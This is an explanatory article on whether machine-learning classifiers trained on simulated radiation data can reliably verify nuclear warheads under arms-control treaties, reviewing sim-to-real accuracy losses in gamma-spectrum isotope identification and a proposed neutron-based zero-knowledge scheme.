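# Classifiers trained on simulations for nuclear treaty verification, and whether they can be relied on with real objects

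## Why warhead inspectors would use a classifier that has never seen a warhead

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state declares to be a nuclear warhead really is one. A treaty requiring states to dismantle warheads would depend on it, because a state could otherwise send dummies to the dismantling plant and keep its weapons. The party checking the declaration, called the inspector, wants to learn as much as possible about the object. The state that owns the object, called the host, wants to prove that it is a warhead and reveal nothing else, because the measurements that would confirm this, such as an X-ray image or a detailed record of the emitted radiation, would also help a rival work out the design.

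Several research groups have proposed using a machine-learning classifier to make the decision. A classifier is a program that assigns a measurement to a class, here "warhead" or "not a warhead", using a rule learned from labelled examples. Warhead measurements are secret, so these groups train their classifiers on computer simulations. The program would first process data from a real warhead during an actual inspection, when its output would determine the verdict.

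### What arms treaties have counted

Neither of the two START treaties between Washington and Moscow required inspectors to confirm that an object counted as a warhead really was one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START I, signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check only that a missile did not exceed the maximum for its type. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side declared how many warheads were on each missile, and inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each carry a single warhead back through the atmosphere. The host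 could cover the re-entry vehicles. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count.

An inspector could therefore establish that a missile had three covered shapes on its front end, but not that any of them was a nuclear weapon. This hardly mattered for that treaty, because a host that passed off an empty shell as a warhead would only have used up part of its own allowance. A host could gain by declaring a real warhead to be something harmless, and the treaty's radiation checks guarded against this. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed detectors only to show that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes the neutron-detecting equipment that American inspectors took to Russia for these checks. *List Mode Inference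 Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Padilla, Komkov and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of check "absence verification".

Dismantlement reverses the host's incentive. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that limits on missiles and bombers leave large stocks of surplus warheads untouched, so a treaty aimed at deep cuts would have to cover the warheads themselves. Under such a treaty, the host gets credit for every warhead it gives up, which gives it a reason to make convincing fakes.

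No such treaty is in prospect. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not accept. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks soon. By December there were still no negotiations, bilateral or otherwise, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

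On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals. The Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which is mildly encouraging. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility*, counts advance notice of missile launches among the more feasible next steps, and treats a shared ceiling on deployed missiles and bombers as far more ambitious. Checking individual warheads would go further than either. Nobody is negotiating a treaty that would use the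 classifiers, so there is still time to find out whether they work.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

The oldest idea is a checklist, called the attribute method. The host and inspector agree on properties that any warhead should have, then measure whether the object has them. They might agree, for example, that a warhead contains at least two kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure) and that its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above some value typical of weapons material. The method needs no reference object, but the list is hard to choose. Thresholds tight enough to describe real warheads may be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out, while loose thresholds would let through plutonium in some other form.

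The template method replaces the checklist with a comparison. Both parties accept one warhead as genuine and then test whether other objects match it, so they don't have to define what a warhead is like. For example, they could record its gamma spectrum and require the next hundred objects to produce the same one. A gamma spectrum is a count of gamma rays by energy, in which each radioactive isotope produces its own pattern of peaks. If the inspector accepts a fake as the reference object, or "golden copy", they will also approve every fake that matches it. Hecla and Danagoulian suggested in 2018 that the inspector should pick the golden copy at random, with little notice, from weapons in the field. Padilla and colleagues doubt that this could work for anything except land-based missiles, because submarine and aircraft weapons move about too easily. They also note that papers on template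 systems often leave the problem to future work.

Both methods start from measurements that the host cannot show to anyone. The usual solution is an information barrier, which is equipment or software that processes the secret data and gives the inspector only a pass or a fail. It can be pictured as a sealed box with a detector and a computer inside and a green and a red lamp outside. The inspector needs authentication, an assurance that the instrument measures correctly and that the green lamp does not come on regardless of the measurement. The host needs certification, an assurance that the box leaks no secrets and is safe to use near a weapon. Both become harder as the hardware gets more complicated, since the parties may have to vouch for individual electronic components.

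A zero-knowledge protocol tries to do without the secret data. In cryptography, where the term originated, it means a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads, and *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses photographic film. The host secretly exposes two films with the negative of the warhead's radiographic shadow and seals them in boxes. The parties then place an object in front of each box and irradiate it. If the objects match the negatives, the positive and negative images add up to a uniform grey, so the films show no picture.

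A cheating host could prepare one film to suit the golden copy and the other to suit a decoy, so the inspector decides at random which film goes behind which object. The cheating then goes undetected with probability 1/2 in one round and (1/2)ⁿ in *n* independent rounds, which is below one in a thousand for ten rounds. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the scheme experimentally. The inspector still needs a genuine warhead to compare against, so the golden copy problem remains. A group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has since proposed a zero-knowledge protocol based on deep learning, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

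### Training on invented objects

A learned classifier looks attractive because it needs no golden copy at the inspection, and its output is the one-word answer that an information barrier would let through. *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation* (Withorne, 2020) describes a classification model as one that predicts discrete values, such as yes or no to whether an item is X. To train one, developers show the program many measurements labelled with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Training can draw on thousands of energy channels at once, whereas a person writing an attribute checklist has to decide in advance which few properties matter.

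The host's secrecy rules out training the classifier on measurements of real warheads, because a gamma spectrum good enough to train on would also reveal something about the design. Having the host train the program privately on its own weapons would not help much, since the inspector would then have to trust a rule without being able to examine where it came from. Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, also had a more practical reason, as they wanted data that researchers anywhere could use, including those in states without nuclear weapons. Padilla and colleagues chose open data even though they accept that more restricted data might give better performance.

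Komkov and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describe how they make a training example from start to finish. They begin with a hypothetical object generated by an algorithm that Nelson and Sokkappa published in 2008. The object is a sphere of fissile material, such as plutonium that is 94% plutonium-239, surrounded by layers of shielding. The algorithm picks the shielding materials and thicknesses at random from set ranges, which Nelson and Sokkappa derived from physical principles and bounding cases without using weapon designs.

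A Sandia program called GADRAS then calculates which gamma rays the plutonium emits and how many get through the shielding at each energy. Next, it applies the detector response, which accounts for how a real detector broadens sharp lines into peaks and records too low an energy for gamma rays that deposit only part of their energy in it. Komkov and colleagues used the standard response of one commercial germanium detector and added the natural background radiation of Albuquerque, New Mexico. The result is a list of 8,127 numbers, one for each energy channel from 20 keV to 3.27 MeV, which they scaled to add up to one so that the strength of the source would not matter.

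The last step is to label each simulated object, which is easy because the computer that generated it already has its exact composition. Objects whose plutonium or uranium meets the chosen purity are labelled "weapons-grade". The other class contains plutonium and uranium below that purity, along with random mixtures of medical, industrial and natural isotopes. The classifier therefore learns to recognise weapons-grade material inside random spherical shells, which is related to recognising a warhead but is a different task.

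GADRAS is built for speed. A slower and more general way to produce such data is Monte Carlo simulation, which follows many random particle histories one at a time. For each particle the program draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and sets the distance to the next collision at

*s* = −ln(ξ) / μ,

where μ is the average number of collisions per centimetre in that material. With μ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.3, the particle travels 2.4 centimetres. The program then draws what happens there: the material absorbs the particle, or the particle scatters off with a new direction and energy and the process repeats. Particles that reach the detector go into the tally. The random error in the tally shrinks with the square root of the number of histories, so a hundred times as many histories give a tenfold improvement. An error in μ does not shrink at all. A longer run only settles more firmly on the wrong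 answer.

### Two kinds of mistake, three places they come from

A decoy, often called a "hoax" in technical papers, is an object presented as a genuine warhead that is not one, or that lacks declared material. False acceptance means passing a decoy as genuine, which leaves the inspector's side believing that a weapon is gone when the host still has it. A false alarm means rejecting a genuine item, so a host that has kept its word is accused of cheating. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* covers both errors in its goals for an inspection, which must identify hoaxes, confirm genuine items and protect privacy.

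Most classifiers produce a score, and the designers choose the minimum score for calling an object a warhead. A stricter threshold means fewer false acceptances but more false alarms, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how errors would affect either party. If a treaty covers 1,000 genuine warheads and the false-alarm rate is 2%, an honest host will face about 20 false accusations. Measuring those 20 again will clear most of them if the cause was chance variation in the number of gamma rays detected, but they will fail every time if they all share a design that falls on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

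Errors that repeat like this are characteristic of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. For a warhead classifier, this difference can arise in three places.

The training data may not include decoys, so the classifier could falsely accept one as a warhead. The "not a warhead" class that Komkov and colleagues built contains hospital isotopes, industrial sources and lower-grade nuclear material, none of which is a deliberate imitation. A good score against them is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a host trying to deceive inspectors. A larger random sample would not settle the matter, because such a host would study the classifier before choosing its decoy.

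The training data may also lack some genuine designs, which would usually cause a false alarm, with the classifier rejecting a real warhead. Random layered spheres cover a wide range of designs, but only the host can tell whether its own weapons fall within that range. If the host complained that they don't, it would reveal something about them to the inspector.

Finally, the simulation may get the physics or the detector wrong, which can shift the classifier's verdict in either direction. Komkov and colleagues note that their own data are simplified in this way, with no random counting noise, one fixed background and perfect energy calibration. Researchers call the mismatch between simulated and measured data, and the resulting loss of accuracy, the sim-to-real gap. A laboratory with a detector and a few ordinary radioactive sources can study much of this gap without access to secret information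 by training a classifier on simulated spectra and testing it on measured ones.

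## How much accuracy was lost when simulated training met real detectors

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has run this kind of test twice, using ordinary radioactive sources. Both studies trained a classifier to identify isotopes in simulated gamma spectra, then tested it on measured spectra. They also tried to recover the lost accuracy through domain adaptation, which means adjusting a classifier trained on one kind of data with a limited amount of data from the setting where it will be used. *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (Lalor, Adams and Hagen, 2024) used a few measured spectra labeled with the correct isotopes, while *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) used unlabeled measured spectra.

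### A quarter of the answers wrong

In 2018, staff at the laboratory measured spectra from 32 isotopes with two types of handheld detector. One type used a lanthanum bromide crystal and the other used sodium iodide, which is cheaper but blurs the peaks more. Some sources were bare, and others sat behind steel, lead or polyethylene. After removing corrupted and empty files, the team had 15,091 lanthanum bromide spectra and 10,440 sodium iodide spectra, each showing a single isotope on top of natural background. They kept 15% of each set for the final test, including about 2,260 lanthanum bromide spectra.

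The simulated spectra came from GADRAS, the Sandia program that Komkov and colleagues also used. For each detector, Lalor and colleagues produced a million training spectra in under 15 minutes on a laptop, varying the distance to the source, the height of the detector, the energy calibration and the shielding. With access to the real data, they fitted the mix of simulated background radiation to measured backgrounds and estimated realistic count rates and signal strengths empirically. A team with no measurements from the place of use would probably have simulated it less accurately.

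The classifier trained only on simulation named the right isotope in 74.5% of the measured lanthanum bromide spectra. The choice of network made little difference, as four designs all scored between 74% and 76%. Lalor and colleagues warn that their measured data are relatively simple, with one isotope at a time and a strong signal, and that a network trained on about 500 real spectra gets every test spectrum right. Because the task is easy, the later repairs are less impressive and the original loss is more striking. Since training on real data allows a perfect score, nearly all of the errors must come from the mismatch between simulation and measurement.

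The wrong answers also came with high confidence. On average, the simulation-only classifier was more certain of its answers than the corrected version described below, although it was wrong more than five times as often. Even so, Lalor and colleagues found in the 2026 study that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one about 90% of the time. An operator could therefore set aside the most uncertain spectra for a second look, but could not assume that an answer with a stated confidence of 99% had a 99% chance of being right.

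### How simulated and measured data can differ

Lalor and colleagues sort the possible mismatches into three formal types. Let *x* be a spectrum and *y* the isotope that produced it. Pₛ is the probability distribution of the simulated data (the "source domain"), and Pₜ is the distribution of the measured data (the "target domain"). The classifier learns Pₛ(*y* | *x*), the probability of each isotope given a spectrum, and it works in the field only if Pₛ(*y* | *x*) is close to Pₜ(*y* | *x*).

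Covariate shift means that the mix of spectra changes while the right answer for any given spectrum stays the same:

Pₛ(*x*) ≠ Pₜ(*x*), while Pₛ(*y* | *x*) = Pₜ(*y* | *x*).

For example, a detector may measure far more shielded sources in use than there were in training. The classifier was trained on few such spectra, but what it learned about them is still correct.

Prior shift means that the isotopes turn up in different proportions, although each one still produces the same spectra:

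Pₛ(*y*) ≠ Pₜ(*y*), while Pₛ(*x* | *y*) = Pₜ(*x* | *y*).

Suppose a noisy spectrum from a handheld detector is three times as likely to arise from isotope A as from isotope B. If A and B were equally common in training, the classifier will give A a 75% chance. If B is ten times as common as A where the detector is used, the correct probability is 3/(3 + 10), or 23%. A warhead classifier trained on equal numbers of warheads and other objects would have the same problem at a dismantling plant where almost every object is a genuine warhead.

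Concept shift means that the same isotope produces different spectra in the two settings:

Pₛ(*x* | *y*) ≠ Pₜ(*x* | *y*).

Gain drift is a typical cause of concept shift. If a detector's amplification rises by 1%, the caesium-137 peak at 662 keV appears at about 669 keV, so a rule based on the old position starts to fail. Extra shielding also counts as concept shift, because it changes the spectra that a given isotope produces, so the types of shift overlap more than their formulas suggest. Lalor and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest type to repair without labels.

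They also measured how much the simulated lanthanum bromide spectra differed from the measured ones by training a simple linear model to tell them apart. Given random pairs with one of each, the model correctly identified which was which about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they ran the same test on the classifier's internal representation of the spectra, the figure rose to about 98%.

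Two failures show how such a difference can mislead a classifier. The simulation-only classifier correctly identified potassium-40, a natural isotope with an easily recognised peak at 1,460 keV, in only 17% of the measured spectra. Lanthanum bromide crystals give off a weak X-ray signal of their own at 32 keV, which the classifier mistook for the 40 keV X-rays of europium-152. In one measured spectrum of plutonium-239, the classifier reported antimony-124 because of a peak at 603 keV. Lalor and colleagues attribute this peak to trace contamination or to background from activated material. They think the simulations probably left out these contaminants, so the classifier never learned to disregard them.

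### Adding 64 labelled measurements

The remedy in the 2024 study is fine-tuning. The network first trains on the million simulated spectra, and the weights it ends up with (the internal numbers that determine its answers) become the starting point for a second round of training on real ones. In the second round the program takes 64 measured spectra whose isotopes are known. For each one it calculates a loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the correct isotope. A *p* of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The program then changes every adjustable weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the average loss *L*,

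*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size, and repeats this many times. Some layers of the network can stay fixed. Lalor and colleagues sometimes got better results by fixing the output layers and adjusting only the earlier ones. This makes sense if a real detector changes how the peaks look but not which peaks belong to which isotope.

To find out what the simulation contributed, they also trained networks from scratch on the same 64 real spectra. They repeated everything ten times with different random draws. For lanthanum bromide, the 64 real spectra alone gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, and training on simulations first raised that to 95.5%. For sodium iodide, average accuracy was 73.8% with simulation alone, 78.5% with the real spectra alone, and 94.6% with both. With 1,024 real spectra, networks reached 100% with or without simulated training.

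A rough calculation suggests why the combination does so well. If the 32 isotopes are about equally common in the measured data, a random draw of 64 spectra will miss each isotope with probability (31/32)⁶⁴, or 13%, so it will leave out about four of them. A network trained from scratch on that draw cannot identify the missing isotopes, which caps its accuracy at around 87%. The fine-tuned network scored well above that, so it was probably identifying some isotopes for which it had only simulated examples. Neither study tests this directly. If true, it would matter for warheads, because real measurements of some objects could improve the results on others.

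To see which parts of a spectrum influenced the answer, Lalor and colleagues used SHAP, which hides one region at a time and records how much the output changes. The network trained from scratch on a small set of real spectra recognised molybdenum-99 only by a peak at 140.5 keV. That peak comes from technetium-99m, which molybdenum-99 decays into, so the network often mixed up the two. The fine-tuned network also used molybdenum's own peak at 739.5 keV. For plutonium-239, the network trained from scratch relied mostly on the region between 20 and 40 keV, whereas the fine-tuned one used the region around 345, 375 and 413 keV, where human analysts look, especially when there is shielding.

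### Adding real measurements without labels

Labels are often scarce, so in their 2026 study Lalor and colleagues tested how unlabeled real spectra could help. The method they feature most prominently is called feature alignment. Just before its final layer, a network condenses each spectrum into a list of numbers called a feature vector, *z*. The final layer was trained on the feature vectors of simulated spectra, so its output is unreliable if real spectra produce vectors in a different region. Feature alignment retrains the network so that both kinds of spectra produce vectors in the same region.

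For this the program needs a measure of how far apart the two clouds of vectors are. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is such a measure:

MMD² = (1/nₛ²) Σ *k*(zₛ, zₛ′) + (1/nₜ²) Σ *k*(zₜ, zₜ′) − (2/nₛnₜ) Σ *k*(zₛ, zₜ).

nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of simulated and measured spectra, and *k* is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The first sum compares simulated spectra with each other, the second compares measured spectra with each other, and the third compares simulated with measured. If the two sets of spectra coincide, the terms cancel and MMD is zero.

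As an invented example, suppose each vector is a single number and *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2). Two simulated spectra are both at 0, and two measured spectra are both at 2. The similarity is 1 between spectra of the same kind and exp(−2), or 0.135, between a simulated spectrum and a measured one, so MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. If retraining moves the measured spectra to 0.5, their similarity to the simulated spectra rises to 0.88 and MMD² falls to 0.24.

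Training then minimises a sum of two terms,

*L*(simulated) + λ MMD²,

where *L*(simulated) is the ordinary loss on labelled simulated spectra and λ sets the weight of the alignment. The first term keeps the network able to tell isotopes apart, and the second pulls the real spectra towards the simulated ones. With one version of the network, this raised accuracy on measured lanthanum bromide spectra from 0.754 to 0.904, and on sodium iodide from 0.749 to 0.905. Accuracy on potassium-40 with lanthanum bromide went from 17% to 83%.

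| Training data | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only (2024 study) | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| 64 labelled real spectra only | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Simulation, then 64 labelled real spectra | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Simulation only (2026 study) | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Simulation aligned with unlabelled real spectra | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The unlabelled approach does not need measurements with known answers, but in this study it had about 10,500 spectra to draw on (the training share of the lanthanum bromide set), compared with 64 for fine-tuning. Lalor and colleagues leave the question of how few would be enough to future work.

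They compared seven methods on five network designs. Domain-adversarial training did about as well as MMD, and better on some designs. In this method, a second network is trained to distinguish real from simulated features, while the first is trained to produce features that the second can't distinguish. Most of the other methods also helped, but less consistently. Adaptation gave a statistically significant gain in 30 of the 35 pairings of method and network for lanthanum bromide, and in 27 for sodium iodide. DeepCORAL, which matches how the features vary together in the two kinds of data, did best of all on a convolutional network, a type that scans the spectrum with small filters. It raised that network's accuracy on lanthanum bromide from 0.800 to 0.937.

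The failures came from particular combinations of method, network and detector. Mean Teacher adds random counting noise to a real spectrum and trains the network to give the same answer as before. On one network it raised accuracy for sodium iodide from 0.761 to 0.906, but on the convolutional network it lowered accuracy from 0.800 to 0.773 for lanthanum bromide and from 0.818 to 0.759 for sodium iodide. Lalor and colleagues suggest that random noise does not resemble the systematic distortions that separate simulation from measurement. A method based on optimal transport, which pairs real spectra with simulated ones, barely changed the simplest network's accuracy for lanthanum bromide, from 0.743 to 0.747, but raised it from 0.748 to 0.802 for sodium iodide.

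The team could make these comparisons because it had the correct labels for the test spectra. Someone with only unlabelled data could not directly check whether the chosen method had raised accuracy by 15 points or lowered it by six.

Results were much worse on a harder version of the test, in which the classifier trained on GADRAS spectra and then had to estimate the share of each isotope in spectra from Geant4, a Monte Carlo program. The spectra mixed up to 14 of 55 isotopes, and a perfect estimate scored 1. The simulated detector was high-purity germanium, the type that Komkov and colleagues simulated for weapons-grade material. Without adaptation, one network scored 0.653. The best alignment method raised this to 0.691, about a sixth of the way to the 0.895 that the same network scored when trained on labelled Geant4 data. None of the seven methods helped the convolutional network. Switching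 simulation programs was enough to cause a serious loss of accuracy, although the two simulations also modelled somewhat different detectors and containers.

Mixed isotopes resemble a warhead more than a single laboratory source does, so I would give this result more weight than the jump to 90%.

### Classifiers that lost little

Other groups have had much less trouble moving from simulated to measured data. Lalor and colleagues cite Daniel and colleagues, who scored above 90% on real data with a network trained entirely on synthetic spectra, and Khatiwada and colleagues, whose models trained on synthetic spectra roughly matched conventional methods on measured ones. They also cite Moore and colleagues, who got mixed results from combining simulated and measured data.

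*GAMMA_FLOW* (Rädle, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025), from Germany's federal agencies for the environment and radiation protection, describes a program trained on simulated spectra of americium-241, cobalt-60, caesium-137 and europium-152, together with measured spectra of pure background. The program was right 94.8% of the time on measurements from a different detector. Every error confused an isotope with background rather than with another isotope, typically when the source was barely strong enough to detect.

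GAMMA_FLOW is much simpler than the Pacific Northwest networks. It stores the average training spectrum of each isotope as a template, then looks for the non-negative amounts of each template that add up most closely to the new spectrum. If *x* is the measured spectrum, *L* the table of templates and *s* the list of amounts, the program picks the *s* that minimises

‖*x* − *sL*ᵀ‖².

For one measured spectrum, the program's output was 16% caesium-137 and 83% background. Because the program has so few adjustable parameters, it is less able to fit quirks of the simulation.

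The task was also easier. Four isotopes with distinctive peaks are much harder to confuse than 32, and including measured background in the training data removed one source of mismatch. Rädle and colleagues say that isotopes with similar spectra can be confused and that performance depends strongly on the dataset. Their result shows that a classifier trained on simulations can lose little accuracy on real data when it has to distinguish only a few isotopes with distinct spectra, so it does not contradict the 25-point loss at Pacific Northwest.

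Rädle and colleagues also removed one isotope from the training data and then ran the program on that isotope's spectra. The program can only rebuild a spectrum from the templates it has, so its version of an unknown isotope's spectrum lacks some real peaks and contains false ones. Cosine similarity measures how well the original and rebuilt spectra match, and equals 1 when their shapes are identical. A cut-off somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9 separated known from unknown isotopes adequately. However, they chose the cut-off knowing which spectra came from the missing isotope, and an inspector using this method to catch decoys would not know that.

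Template methods of this kind may also suit a setting that tolerates few false alarms. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with an older, related template-based method on simulated drives through a city. At up to one false alarm an hour, the best network identified 29.5% of the hidden sources and the template-based method 26.3%. At one false alarm in eight hours, the network identified 13.9% and the template-based method 20.3%. All the data were simulated, so the comparison does not measure the gap between simulated and real performance.

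### Pictures of uranium containers

Sandia ran into the same gap with photographs several years earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, has more images than its staff can review, and real training images of nuclear equipment are scarce. For *Synthetic Training Images for Real-World Object Detection* (2020), Gastelum, Shead and Higgins trained a classifier to recognise the remote manipulator arms that workers use to handle radioactive material. It scored 86% when trained and tested on real photographs, and 90% when trained and tested on computer-generated images. When trained on computer-generated images and tested on real photographs, it scored about 55%. Always answering "arm" would have scored 54%, because 220 of the 411 photographs showed one.

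The team then built a larger collection, called Limbo, with a million computer-generated images of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, reports how classifiers trained on such images performed on real photographs. The first classifiers, trained on cylinders and empty backgrounds, found about half of the real cylinders, and only about 28% of the images they flagged contained one. When the team added lookalikes such as propane tanks and beer kegs to the training images, 58% of the flagged images were correct, but the classifiers found only about 35% of the cylinders. In warhead verification, the equivalent would be fewer false acceptances, where a fake passes as a warhead, and more false alarms,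 where a real warhead is rejected.

Some errors were hard to foresee. The models mistook people for uranium cylinders because the early training images had no people in them. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall concluded in *But it Looks so Real!* that nobody can generate or find an example of every possible distractor. They also noted that human viewers often took the synthetic images for real ones, so an image that looks convincing to a person may still be poor training material.

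Detectors trained on synthetic images still do worse on real ones. In *Points, Not Pixels* (2026), detectors for storage tanks in overhead imagery scored 0.61 on real images when trained on synthetic images and 0.88 when trained on real ones. The synthetic-trained detector scored 0.97 on synthetic images, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What carries over to warheads

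The percentages do not carry over to warhead verification, because choosing among 32 isotopes is different from giving a yes or no. Many confusions between isotopes would not affect a verdict about a warhead, though mistaking plutonium-239 for antimony-124 would. The pattern of the errors, which fell heavily on particular isotopes, does carry over. A warhead classifier with a weakness like the one for potassium-40 could reject nearly every genuine warhead of one design.

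Part of the gap comes from the detector and its surroundings, and the parties could address it without measuring a weapon. The 32 keV signal that spoiled the potassium results comes from the lanthanum bromide crystal, so it is present whatever the detector measures. Measuring ordinary sources with the inspection instrument would reveal it. The rest comes from the object. Contamination, ageing and small departures from the nominal design vary between objects, and a simulation includes them only if someone thought to add them.

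To correct for the object, both remedies need real measurements of that kind of object, and warhead data are secret. Fine-tuning also needs a correct label for each of the 64 spectra. The staff at Pacific Northwest knew which source they had put in front of the detector, but with warheads, the inspector would face the golden copy problem again, with 64 reference measurements instead of one.

Alignment doesn't need the labels, but it requires more care in choosing the objects. MMD compares whole distributions of measurements and does not use information about which real spectrum belongs with which simulated class. If the real set contains decoys, the training could pull them towards the simulated warheads. Lalor and colleagues leave a milder version of this problem, in which some isotopes are missing from the real data, for future research. At an inspection, the host would supply the objects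 and so would influence what the classifier learned.

The final test also favored the classifier, because the test spectra were a random share of the same 2018 measurements that supplied the real training spectra, with the same 32 isotopes, detector types and kinds of shielding. The score of 96% therefore measures accuracy on spectra similar to those used in training. Nobody in either study chose sources or shielding to fool the classifier, as a cheating host would.

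## A Chinese proposal to replace the reference warhead with a neural network

A four-person team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing has designed a classifier for warheads themselves that takes into account that the host may cheat. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes firing neutrons at the object, scrambling the neutrons that come out so that they do not reveal its design, and using a neural network trained on simulations to determine whether the object is genuine. The network replaces the golden copy, the reference warhead that template methods need.

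Lyu and colleagues give three reasons for getting rid of the golden copy. The inspector cannot know it is genuine, nobody can guarantee it will not leak secrets during the comparison, and it covers only one design, so a host with six types of warhead would need six golden copies.

Template researchers have partial answers to the problems of authenticity and secrecy. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) proposes keeping a randomly picked reference under joint custody on the way to the inspection. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that the inspector can compare two objects without learning the composition of either. The limit to one design is harder to get around,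 because a template can only match objects like itself, and this is the best argument for trying a classifier.

### From the neutron source to the detectors

The measurement starts with an americium-lithium source, which Lyu and colleagues chose because they wanted neutrons below 1 MeV. Neutrons of any energy can split uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. Uranium-238 rarely splits unless the neutron has more than about 1 MeV. The source therefore splits uranium-235 but very little uranium-238, even if the object contains far more uranium-238.

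The centre of the object is 30 cm from the source. Each fission releases two or three new neutrons, with an average energy of about 2 MeV, and some of these split further nuclei before they can escape. If each neutron leads to an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, and *k* is below 1, a single neutron gives rise to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

With *k* = 0.6 (an invented value) the total is 2.5, and with *k* = 0.4 it is 1.7. Removing fissile material therefore lowers the signal in two ways, because the source starts fewer chains and each chain is shorter.

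The neutrons then reach a 10 cm thick polyethylene plate with a 20 by 20 grid of holes. The host fills 60% of the holes with polyethylene rods, in a random pattern that the inspector does not see. Polyethylene is rich in hydrogen, which slows and deflects neutrons, so more of them pass through the open holes. Lyu and colleagues take the idea of a scrambling wall from a 2017 paper by Yan Jie, whose method still compared the result with a template.

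An array of bubble detectors stands behind the plate. Each detector holds superheated droplets in a solid medium, and a neutron with enough energy turns a droplet into a visible bubble. An inspector can read the detector by counting the bubbles. The detectors do not respond to gamma rays, and they contain no electronics that could hide a back door. In the simulation, Lyu and colleagues count only neutrons above 500 keV, to exclude those that come straight from the source. This cut-off would still let through any source neutrons between 500 keV and 1 MeV.

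Without the plate, the simulated readings form a round patch that reveals the object's shape. The plate breaks this patch into a mottled pattern that changes whenever the host moves the rods, so one warhead can produce many different readings. The host can fill 240 of the 400 holes in about 10¹¹⁵ ways, too many to simulate them all, so Lyu and colleagues simulate a sample and train the network to find the boundary around the readings that genuine objects can produce.

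### One published warhead and its fakes

A script describes each simulated scene, including the source, object, hole pattern and detectors, and passes it to MCNP5, a widely used Monte Carlo program. Each run produces one training example, made up of the detector readings and a label. The number of readings is unclear because Lyu and colleagues describe an array of 256 detectors in one place and 1,024 in another. The readings they plot come from the larger array.

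The only genuine warhead Lyu and colleagues describe is a simplified model that Steve Fetter and colleagues published in 1990. It has a hollow core of 12 kg of uranium, 96.3% of it uranium-235, inside layers of beryllium, depleted uranium, high explosive and aluminium. However, the dimensions and density that Lyu and colleagues list for the core give a mass of about 9.7 kg. A Monte Carlo program calculates with dimensions and densities, so if those values went into the simulation, the simulated core had about a fifth less uranium than the paper states.

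The team made fakes by changing the warhead's uranium. One fake has the same structure as the warhead, but its core contains only 49% uranium-235, about half as much of the fissile isotope as the real core. Another is missing 4 kg of uranium, a third of the uranium in the core. The team also simulated objects with lead in place of fissile material, and loose pieces of low-enriched uranium.

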